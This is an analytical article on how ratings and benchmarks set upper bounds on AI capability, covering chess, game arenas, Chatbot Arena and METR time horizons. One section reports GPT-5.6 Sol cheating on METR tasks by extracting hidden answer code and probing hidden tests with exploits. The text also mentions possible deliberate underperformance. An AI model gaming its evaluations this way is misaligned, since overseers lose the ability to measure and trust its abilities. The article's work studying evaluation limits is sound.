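These rules decide many of the results. The first opponent in *LLM CHESS* picks legal moves at random. When Maxim Saplin ran an early version of the benchmark, no language model won a game against this opponent. In the later study, ordinary language models won 0.7 percent of their games on average, and 71.9 percent of their games ended because they broke the harness's rules. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before replying, won 45.4 percent and broke the rules in 24.4 percent.

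Another 35 models lost all 30 of their games by breaking the rules. With 95 percent confidence, each is at least 390 rating points weaker than a player who moves at random. This upper bound is valid for their results in that harness, but we can learn little from it about their chess skill, because a grandmaster who kept writing moves in the wrong format would also lose every game.

The researchers also measured how much help from other models could improve a player's score. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 32.3 percent against the random player. When it proposed replies alongside two copies of a weaker model, and another model combined the proposals into one answer, the group scored 62.9 percent and finished every game properly. The gain is worth about 220 rating points, although the weaker models they tested alone never beat the random player.

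### A rating with a ceiling built in

Models that did well against the random player then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level has an estimated Chess.com rating of 250, and each further level adds about 125 points. The benchmark calculates the model's performance rating, which is the rating at which its expected score would equal its actual score. It then adds 35 points to offset the disadvantage of always playing Black, since White scores about 54 percent between equal players.

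OpenAI's o3, set to low reasoning effort, had the highest rating. It scored 122.5 points in 197 games, which gives a rating of 723 before the correction and 758 after it. The average Chess.com user is rated 611, and the random player is rated −122.3.

The benchmark searches for ratings no higher than 400 points above the strongest opponent. For o3, that opponent was rated 1,375, so no set of results could have given o3 more than 1,810. A smaller model, o4-mini at medium effort, played only against the lowest level and could not have been rated above 685. At medium effort, o3 won all 48 of its games against the random player. If it had played only those games, its rating could not have exceeded about 313. Testers can raise the ceiling by adding stronger opponents, but a model that beats them all will still be rated at the new ceiling.

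The ceiling didn't matter for o3 because it scored only one point in 33 games against Dragon's tenth level. Counting that point as a win gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 1,090 on o3's rating against this opponent, at low effort and in this harness.

The results at the lower levels are much harder to fit on one scale. The next table compares o3's scores with the scores predicted by its fitted rating, and gives the rating o3 would get from each level's games alone.

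| Dragon's rating | o3's score | Predicted score | o3's rating from these games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 81.8% | 94% | 546 |
| 375 | 72.7% | 88% | 580 |
| 500 | 75.8% | 78% | 733 |
| 625 | 68.2% | 64% | 792 |
| 750 | 71.9% | 46% | 948 |
| 1375 | 3.0% | 2% | 808 |

A tester who had only the games against the 250-rated level would conclude with 95 percent confidence that o3's rating was at most about 705. But the games against the 750-rated level put its rating at no less than about 825. The observers' ratings are again not additive, and here the upper bound from the weak observer is too low.

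Timeouts may explain part of this. In games against Dragon, a model lost if it took more than ten minutes to reply, and timeouts should be about as common against weak opponents as against strong ones. But only OpenAI's models often timed out, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shows a similar pattern, with ratings of 295 and 594 from the same two levels. Dragon's levels may also differ less in strength for language models than for the people whose games set the labels.

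### Questions that weaker models set

Chess testers can always use a stronger engine, but most tasks people give to language models have no equivalent. In *SKATE, A SCALABLE TOURNAMENT EVAL*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six language models test one another instead.

Each question is a short program, and the task is to predict its output. In each of 50 rounds, every model writes one question along with nine wrong answers, and all six models try to answer it. A computer runs the program to find the right answer. The answering model repeatedly chooses among that answer and three of the wrong ones, shown in random order, until the testers have a stable estimate of how often it is right. They discard questions too similar to ones the same model wrote before.

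Each question counts as a game between every pair of models. The model that is right more often wins, and a difference of less than 5 percentage points is a draw. TrueSkill turns the results into a ranking.

To find out whether weak models could test strong ones, Gould and colleagues had four of the weaker models write all the questions. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered them, and the questions clearly separated the two. When the Sonnets also wrote questions, the ranking hardly changed.

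The method works because a computer checks the answers by running the program. A weak model can therefore write a program whose output it cannot predict and still find out who predicted it correctly, whereas a weak chess grader can mistake a good move for a blunder. Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the four models that set questions, wrote none that it could reliably answer itself.

However, ranking six known models doesn't put an upper bound on the strength of any of them. Sonnet 4 came first, so its rating shows how far it was ahead of the other five on these questions. If two new models answered every question correctly, they would draw with each other and look equally strong, even if one could predict the output of programs a thousand times longer. Wrong answers limit a model's score on similar questions, just as losses limit a chess program's rating, but not its score on kinds of questions that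 nobody thought to ask.

A model's rating also depends on which models write the questions. On one question, Gemini 2.0 Flash was always right and Sonnet 3.5 always wrong, although Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall. When the researchers kept only questions that the model that wrote them could answer, most models did best on their own questions. A model with an unusual strength could therefore get a low rating because no other model wrote questions about it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the models might share a blind spot, which no question would then reveal.

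### Public contests

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the competition website Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public platform where language models play one another. The first event was a chess knockout. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* gives the dates as 4 to 7 August, with eight models and at most four games per match. Chessdom reports that o3 won. The other semifinalists were Grok 4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the game as text, without tools or a check on whether their moves were legal.

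Winning three matches takes as few as nine games, which is very little evidence for a rating. The organisers therefore based the leaderboard on a separate tournament in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers' later announcement, quoted by Chessdom, mentions "40+". The standard error of the rating gap between equal players is about 55 points after 40 decisive games and about 35 after 100.

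The results since then have changed quickly.

| Date | Game | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chess knockout | o3 |
| February 2026 | Chess | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash |
| February 2026 | Werewolf | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash |
| March 2026 | Four in a Row | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 676, GPT-5.4 at 585 |

The February results come from Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). Kelly claims first and second place for the two Gemini models only in chess and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to one another to find out who is secretly on the opposing team. The poker tournament was still under way, but The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* credited the two models with first and second place in "all rankings".

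In the March figures from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview entered the Four in a Row list 199 points above the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A gap of that size predicts that the newer model would score 76 percent against the older one. The previous leader's rating was therefore not an upper bound on how well language models could play this game.

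These ratings also compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how the leader would do against people or engines. This is easy to fix for Four in a Row. Programmers solved the game long ago, and adding a perfect program to the pool would show how much the leader could still improve, as MoHex did for the Hex networks.

The same edition of The Aggregate Digest reports that Claude Opus 4.6 entered the poker list in second place, winning an average of 0.32 big blinds per hand. It won this amount from the other models, so the figure doesn't show how much a trained exploiter could win from Opus 4.6.

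Some contests are much less formal. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a YouTube channel's match at the fighting game Mortal Kombat II, in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra in all six games. If we treat the games as independent, the result shows with 95 percent confidence that Opus 5.5 leads by at least 75 rating points, but it sets no upper limit on the lead. The article also mentions an experiment in which GPT-6.1 Sol agents beat Opus 5.5 agents six rounds to three at Bed Wars, a team game within Minecraft.

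### One model, two scores

The Mortal Kombat match had to start again because of an argument about the harness, the program each model had written to read the game and press the buttons. The rules allowed a harness to report facts and carry out moves, but the model had to choose the moves. Claude's harness recommended a particular combination whenever Claude's character landed its spear. The organiser ruled that the harness was helping to choose the moves, replaced the advice with plain facts and threw out the unfinished game.

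A harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out by acting in them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, scored GPT-6 Astra twice on the same day. The model got 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It got 99.9 percent on a harness with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment.

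A tester who had seen only the standard result might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond Astra. With a different way of managing its context, the model could do almost all of it. The standard score is a fair basis for comparing models under equal conditions, but it was already far too low as an upper bound on Astra's ability when it was published.

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. A results table from ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44 percent. If Sonnet's score came from the standard harness, it should be compared with GPT-6's 62.7 percent on that harness, which would put Sonnet ahead.

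Small changes to the harness also matter in chess. By default, *LLM CHESS* makes the model ask for the board and the legal moves. The researchers instead included both in the prompt, so that making a move was the only action left. Over 30 games against the random player, o4-mini at low effort improved from 73.3 to 96.7 percent, or about 410 rating points. Grok 3 Mini, also at low effort, gained only about 80 points. Because the gains differ between models, no fixed correction could convert ratings from one harness to the other.

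GameTheAI's *February 2026 Leaderboard* (2026), from a hobby platform, rates the same model separately for text and image input. At noughts and crosses, Gemini 3 Flash was rated 1403 when it read the board as text and 1250 when it saw a picture, although the rules and best moves are the same in both versions. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a leaderboard with two separate chess ratings, one for models that continue a written record of the game and one for models that reason about the position. In April 2026, the top rating was 1810 for continuing the record and 1869 for reasoning.

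### More thinking, more training and borrowed engines

Letting a model think for longer can change its rating, even in the same harness. The next table gives two models' scores against Dragon's lowest level at three settings for reasoning effort, with the ratings that these games alone imply.

| Reasoning effort | o3-mini's score | o3-mini's rating | o4-mini's score | o4-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
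| Low | 10.6% | −85 | 30.3% | 140 |
| Medium | 39.5% | 211 | 53.8% | 311 |
| High | 67.7% | 414 | 61.1% | 364 |

A tester could say with 95 percent confidence from the low-effort games that o3-mini's rating was no higher than about 100. Its rating at high effort was more than 300 points above that bound. The ratings are rough because each cell has only 27 to 40 games, but luck can't account for a difference of 500 points.

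More computation doesn't always help. When several copies of o4-mini proposed moves and another copy chose among them, five proposers did slightly worse than three. Higher effort also caused more timeouts, which lowered some models' ranks. A tester therefore has to try several combinations of settings to find a model's best performance, rather than turning every setting to its maximum.

Further training can also raise the limit on a model's strength. *Mixture of Masters* took a small chess model and trained a separate copy on the games of each of ten grandmasters. Every copy did better than the original against Stockfish's weakest level. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a bound for the published version doesn't cover the versions others make from it.

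Tools have the largest effect. Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines a small language model with a network from Leela Chess Zero that reads the board. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for the combination. Without the chess network, the language model lost all 32 of its games, so the rating of 514 that the researchers gave it must depend on some convention. The drop is still very large, and the strength clearly came from the chess network.

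The questions in SKATE have an even simpler weakness. As Gould and colleagues point out, a model that can run code will answer all of them correctly. Someone could fairly object that running the program or using a chess engine isn't the model's own ability. That is a good objection if we want to measure what the model has learned, but safety decisions usually depend on what the model could do for a user who gives it those tools.

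Anyone who claims that a language model is "no stronger than 1,100 at chess" therefore has to specify the version, reasoning effort, harness and tools. A company that offers the model only through its own service can keep some of these fixed, and the claim may stay true for as long as it does. Nobody can keep them fixed once the weights are public. Even under fixed conditions, the tester has to assume that the model wasn't deliberately playing below its ability.

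### From one game to another

People test language models at chess mainly because they hope the results show something about planning or reasoning in general, and there is some evidence that they do. *LLM CHESS* compared chess ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.69.

The reported significance level implies that the 0.69 correlation comes from only seven models. Its 95 percent range runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so there may be no relationship at all. Even if the true correlation were 0.69, knowing a model's chess rating would narrow the likely range of its programming score by only about a quarter. For example, OpenAI's o1, an earlier reasoning model, reached the 89th percentile of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces, but at low effort it failed to win more than 40 percent of its chess games against a player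 who moved at random.

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence against a single level of game-playing strength. They adapted 100 popular computer games and recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. Seven language models that can also read images played the same games. Because the models are slow, the harness paused the game every second to collect their key presses for the next second.

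The best model averaged 8.5 percent of the median human score, but results varied widely between games. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games, reached 10 to 30 percent of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median person on a few easy ones. They were weakest at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved. A tester who chose a game where the models made almost no progress could have set a very low upper bound, which the same model would have exceeded in another game.

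The 8.5 percent also depends on how Ying and colleagues handled failures. They took the geometric mean of the scores, which would be zero if any score were zero, so they counted every score below 1 percent of the human median as 1 percent. If 35 games out of 100 were complete failures and the minimum had been 0.1 percent, the average would have been about 3.8 percent. The figures are also probably out of date, since the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On ARC-AGI-3, which also tests whether a player can learn unfamiliar rules, Grok's score rose from 2.11 to 10.05 percent between versions released six weeks apart, according to ARC Prize.

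A model may also be better at evaluating games than at playing them. In *EVALUATING LANGUAGE MODELS' EVALUATIONS OF GAMES*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to predict the results of unfamiliar board games they had not played. For 78 of these games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. At medium effort, o3's predictions were close to these estimates in 83 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for people. At low effort, it played chess only slightly better than an average online player. The two tasks and settings differ, but using o3's chess rating as an upper bound on its ability to evaluate games in general would probably have set the bound too low.

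Success in one game sometimes carries over to another. The two Gemini models that led Game Arena's chess list in February 2026 also led in Werewolf. The two games have almost nothing in common, so the models' general ability may explain both results. Opus 5.5 won at Mortal Kombat but lost at Bed Wars, which suggests that success doesn't always carry over, though it faced a different version of GPT in each game and both contests were short.

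Testers can reduce their dependence on any one game by using many. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that covers ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and conversation games. The system fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the results and weights the games so that those with the most matches don't dominate. It also describes each game by the skills it requires, so users can see which skills the collection leaves out.

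The system plays about 62 percent fewer games by concentrating on pairs whose order is still unresolved. This is sensible for a ranking, because if one model has beaten another 20 times in a row, more games are unlikely to change their order. But a tester who wanted an upper bound would have to keep the match going until the winner dropped a point.

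## Language models rated by human votes and by timed tasks

Most requests to a language model don't end in a win or a loss. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and took the name Arena in January 2026, produces a winner by asking the user to choose. Willison (2025) describes the procedure in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly selected models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. The site counts each vote as a game between the two models. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes gives each model a rating on an Elo-like scale.

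### What a vote measures

If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer its answer about 64 percent of the time. The rating reflects how often people prefer a model's answers, not how strongly they prefer them. Suppose model A gives slightly clearer answers than model B to nine prompts in ten and a dangerously wrong answer to the tenth. If voters notice every difference, A will lead by 382 points, the same as if its tenth answer had been only slightly worse than B's.

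Tang and colleagues' eight datasets included votes on 129 language models, with an average of about 23,000 comparisons per model. Elo predicted the votes about as well as the more flexible systems. Its average loss was 0.661, the same as Elo2k's, and the pairwise method's was 0.662. With so many votes per model, a flexible system should have been able to learn any large cycles, so there probably weren't many. Adding up rating gaps may therefore be safer for votes than for some games.

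A loss of 0.661 is still close to a coin toss, and is about what we would see if the favourite had a 63 percent chance of winning each vote. Some of this unpredictability reflects differences in taste, and some probably comes from voters who can't tell which answer is better.

Suppose model A's answer is better than model B's every time, but voters notice in only 10 percent of cases and otherwise choose at random. A then gets 55 percent of the votes, a lead of 35 rating points. After 10,000 votes, the 95 percent upper limit on its lead is about 41 points. That limit is correct for votes by these people on these prompts, but it doesn't limit how much better A's answers are, because even a model that was right every time could not have scored higher with voters who notice so little. Unnoticed differences bring the ratings closer together, as draws do in correspondence chess, and collecting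 more votes doesn't fix this.

Voters who confidently prefer the worse answer distort ratings more than voters who guess. Suppose model A is better than model B, but voters correctly choose A's answer 20 percent of the time, mistakenly choose B's 30 percent of the time and guess on the rest. A then gets 45 percent of the votes and a rating 35 points lower than B's. This is Manheim's problem of the grandmaster grading a stronger program, except that most voters spend much less time on an answer than a grandmaster would on a move.

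### Private tests and published scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the site's practices have distorted the ranking. Some companies could privately test several variants of a model before releasing one, and withhold scores they didn't like. The most they found was 27 private variants tested by one company.

Choosing the highest of many uncertain scores makes the winner look better than it is. If a company submits 27 identical variants, and each rating has a 95 percent margin of error of 27 points either way, the highest-rated variant will on average appear about 28 points too strong.

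LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts that this bias exists but disputes its size. According to the reply, the paper's claim of a boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

That estimate is reasonable for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high on average. The bias also shrinks as new people vote, because luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect theirs, and another 3,000 votes would halve it.

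Real variants differ, though, so a company that tests 27 of them also learns which style voters like best. In LMArena's view, this helps companies identify and release better models. But if voters reward a confident tone as well as a correct answer, the company may raise its rating without making the model more accurate. Calculating the effect of sampling luck doesn't resolve this part of the dispute.

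The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by training on Arena data. The paper claimed a gain of 112 percent. LMArena objects that the experiment behind this figure used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with another language model as the judge, so it doesn't show how human voters would respond. LMArena also rejects the claim that submitting the same model twice gave substantially different scores. The two ratings were 1069 and 1054, with margins of error wide enough that the 15-point difference is less than one standard error.

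LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. It also promised to state explicitly that every company may test multiple variants.

A lucky variant makes the released model look too strong rather than too weak, so it is the less serious problem for someone who needs an upper bound. The more serious problem is that the site publishes results only for publicly available models, so the top rating doesn't limit how strong a company's private models may already be. The site also shows the best models to voters more often, which helps it rank them accurately, but the first-placed model still has no stronger opponent to lose to.

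### Tasks as opponents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks instead of against opponents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 percent time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the kind of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

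METR measures how long the tasks take people by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete them as fast as they can. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these people know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job, so a 2-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

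In the version that METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, each model typically attempts each task eight times. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Elo's formula has the same shape:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The logarithm of the model's horizon h acts as the model's rating, and the logarithm of the task's length t acts as the task's rating. If β is 1, a task one-tenth as long as the model's horizon is like an opponent rated 400 points below the model, and each doubling of t raises the task's rating by about 120 points.

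METR fits a separate β for each model, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It is much like the consistency number that Bertrand and colleagues gave each chess player. The next table shows the predictions for a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success | Equivalent Elo lead over the task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 92% | 427 |
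| 1.2 hours | 80% | 240 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 30 hours | 37% | −96 |
| 120 hours | 20% | −240 |

A "12-hour model" of this kind would thus fail one task in five that takes a person little more than an hour.

METR fits each model's results separately, against human times, so a model's horizon, unlike its Elo rating, doesn't change when others join the list. The method assumes that human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are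 tenfold increases.

Tasks also never adapt to a model, as human opponents can. KataGo lost to an adversary trained to exploit its weaknesses, but timed tasks don't test a model this way, so a time horizon gives no information about its worst-case performance.

### Running out of hard tasks

A model's failures on long tasks put an upper bound on its time horizon, just as losses put an upper bound on a chess program's rating. None of METR's 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the strongest opponent they provide for the model in the table is rated only 96 Elo points above it.

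Suppose the testers have five tasks of 30 hours each. With β still at 0.6, the formula predicts that a model with a 12-hour horizon will complete 1.8 of them on average, a model with a 50-hour horizon 2.9, and a model with a 200-hour horizon 3.8. Luck can easily change any of these results by one task, so five tasks can't reliably tell the three models apart.

Eight attempts at a task often provide little more information than one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

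METR reached this measurement ceiling in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added the model to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) released the current suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The March analysis found that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labeled as 16 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

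Near the ceiling, the horizon also depends heavily on the fitted curve. METR's March analysis put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

A few careless failures on very easy tasks made Opus 4.6 look stronger, whereas occasional crashes make a chess program look weaker than it is. A steep curve gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability, so accounting for a few of them requires a shallower curve. The shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

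Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of its high scores on a few machine-learning problems. METR found that most of the reasonable changes to its method reduce the 50 percent horizons of recent models. This would help a tester who wanted an upper bound, but other corrections raise the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent.

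### One set of attempts, three horizons

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

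| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The figure of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, but it comes from tasks of at most 30 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so there was almost no data left to limit how far the curve extended. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

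METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is fair for crediting a model only with what it has honestly done, but wrong for an upper bound, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task properly. To be safe, the tester has to count those attempts as successes. This gives a time horizon far beyond the range that the tasks can measure, so the results set no useful upper limit on GPT-5.6 Sol.

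The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

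These failures are good evidence for an upper bound on how well the tested models do such work under those conditions. But identifying them again depends on human judgement. METR's researchers can recognise a useless evaluation as long as they design evaluations better than the models do. If a future model designs an evaluation whose value the researchers can't see, they may record it as another failure.

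### "Cannot rule out"

A company that has promised extra safeguards above some level of ability needs to know whether a model is below that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a threshold called Critical for the most dangerous abilities. According to Reuters, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level.

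The August wording concerns the upper limit, not the best estimate, which allows a company to act before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability. Suppose a company had promised to add safeguards once a model's horizon reached 100 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is counted as failure, the upper limit is 40 hours, and the company could rule out with 95 percent confidence that the model had reached the threshold. If the cheating is left out, the best estimate is still below 100 hours, but the upper limit is 11,400 hours, so the company could not rule it out. If the cheating is counted as success, the company would have to assume that the model had probably passed the threshold.

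Acting on the upper limit is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm. But if the tests are too easy to measure new models' ability, every new model, including harmless ones, will have an upper limit above the threshold. Companies and testers then look for other evidence.

METR's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, relied on both a time-horizon estimate and information about the model itself. The upper end of the estimate was only 350 minutes. METR also found no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on, and called it a "low-risk incremental improvement" over a model METR had already assessed.

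For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon could no longer help set an upper limit. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. As with the Bayesian rating of a player who has won every game, the upper limit comes mainly from what the testers believed beforehand. The conclusion may well be correct, but the reasoning is weakest for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind of model the threshold is meant to identify.

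Anthropic set itself a different threshold, which is met when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim. METR looked at internal test scores, including those of three unreleased models, as well as training information and staff interviews.

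METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, slightly below the threshold of 2. The range is much too wide to rule out a true factor above 2.

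This kind of evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Anyone can recalculate an Elo limit from a list of results, but readers of this assessment have to rely on METR's judgement of documents they can't see.

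### What survives as trend and rank

Many of the errors that invalidate an upper bound don't affect a trend. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, but the time horizons take to double is unchanged. Scaling every horizon by the same factor is like adding a constant to every Elo rating.

ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times to test how far this protection extends. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

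An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave its longest tasks to unusually fast people, a tenfold increase in measured time might correspond to a sixteenfold increase for a typical professional. A measured doubling time of 4 months would then correspond to a true one of about 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler says this bias can't be tested with the published data.

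Even if the trend on METR's tasks is reliable, the trend in ordinary work may be different. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do on real research tasks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a slower trend elsewhere wouldn't mean that its software results are wrong.

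Rankings have a similar advantage, because models that attempt the same tasks or answer the same voters share many of the same errors. But first place doesn't imply any particular level of ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

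The trend does not give a reliable upper bound on the next model. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and doubling every four months would give about 24 hours in June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Both intervals METR reported for that model include 24 hours, so the results agree with the trend. But the wider interval also includes 1,000 hours, so a model that far above the trend could have produced much the same results.
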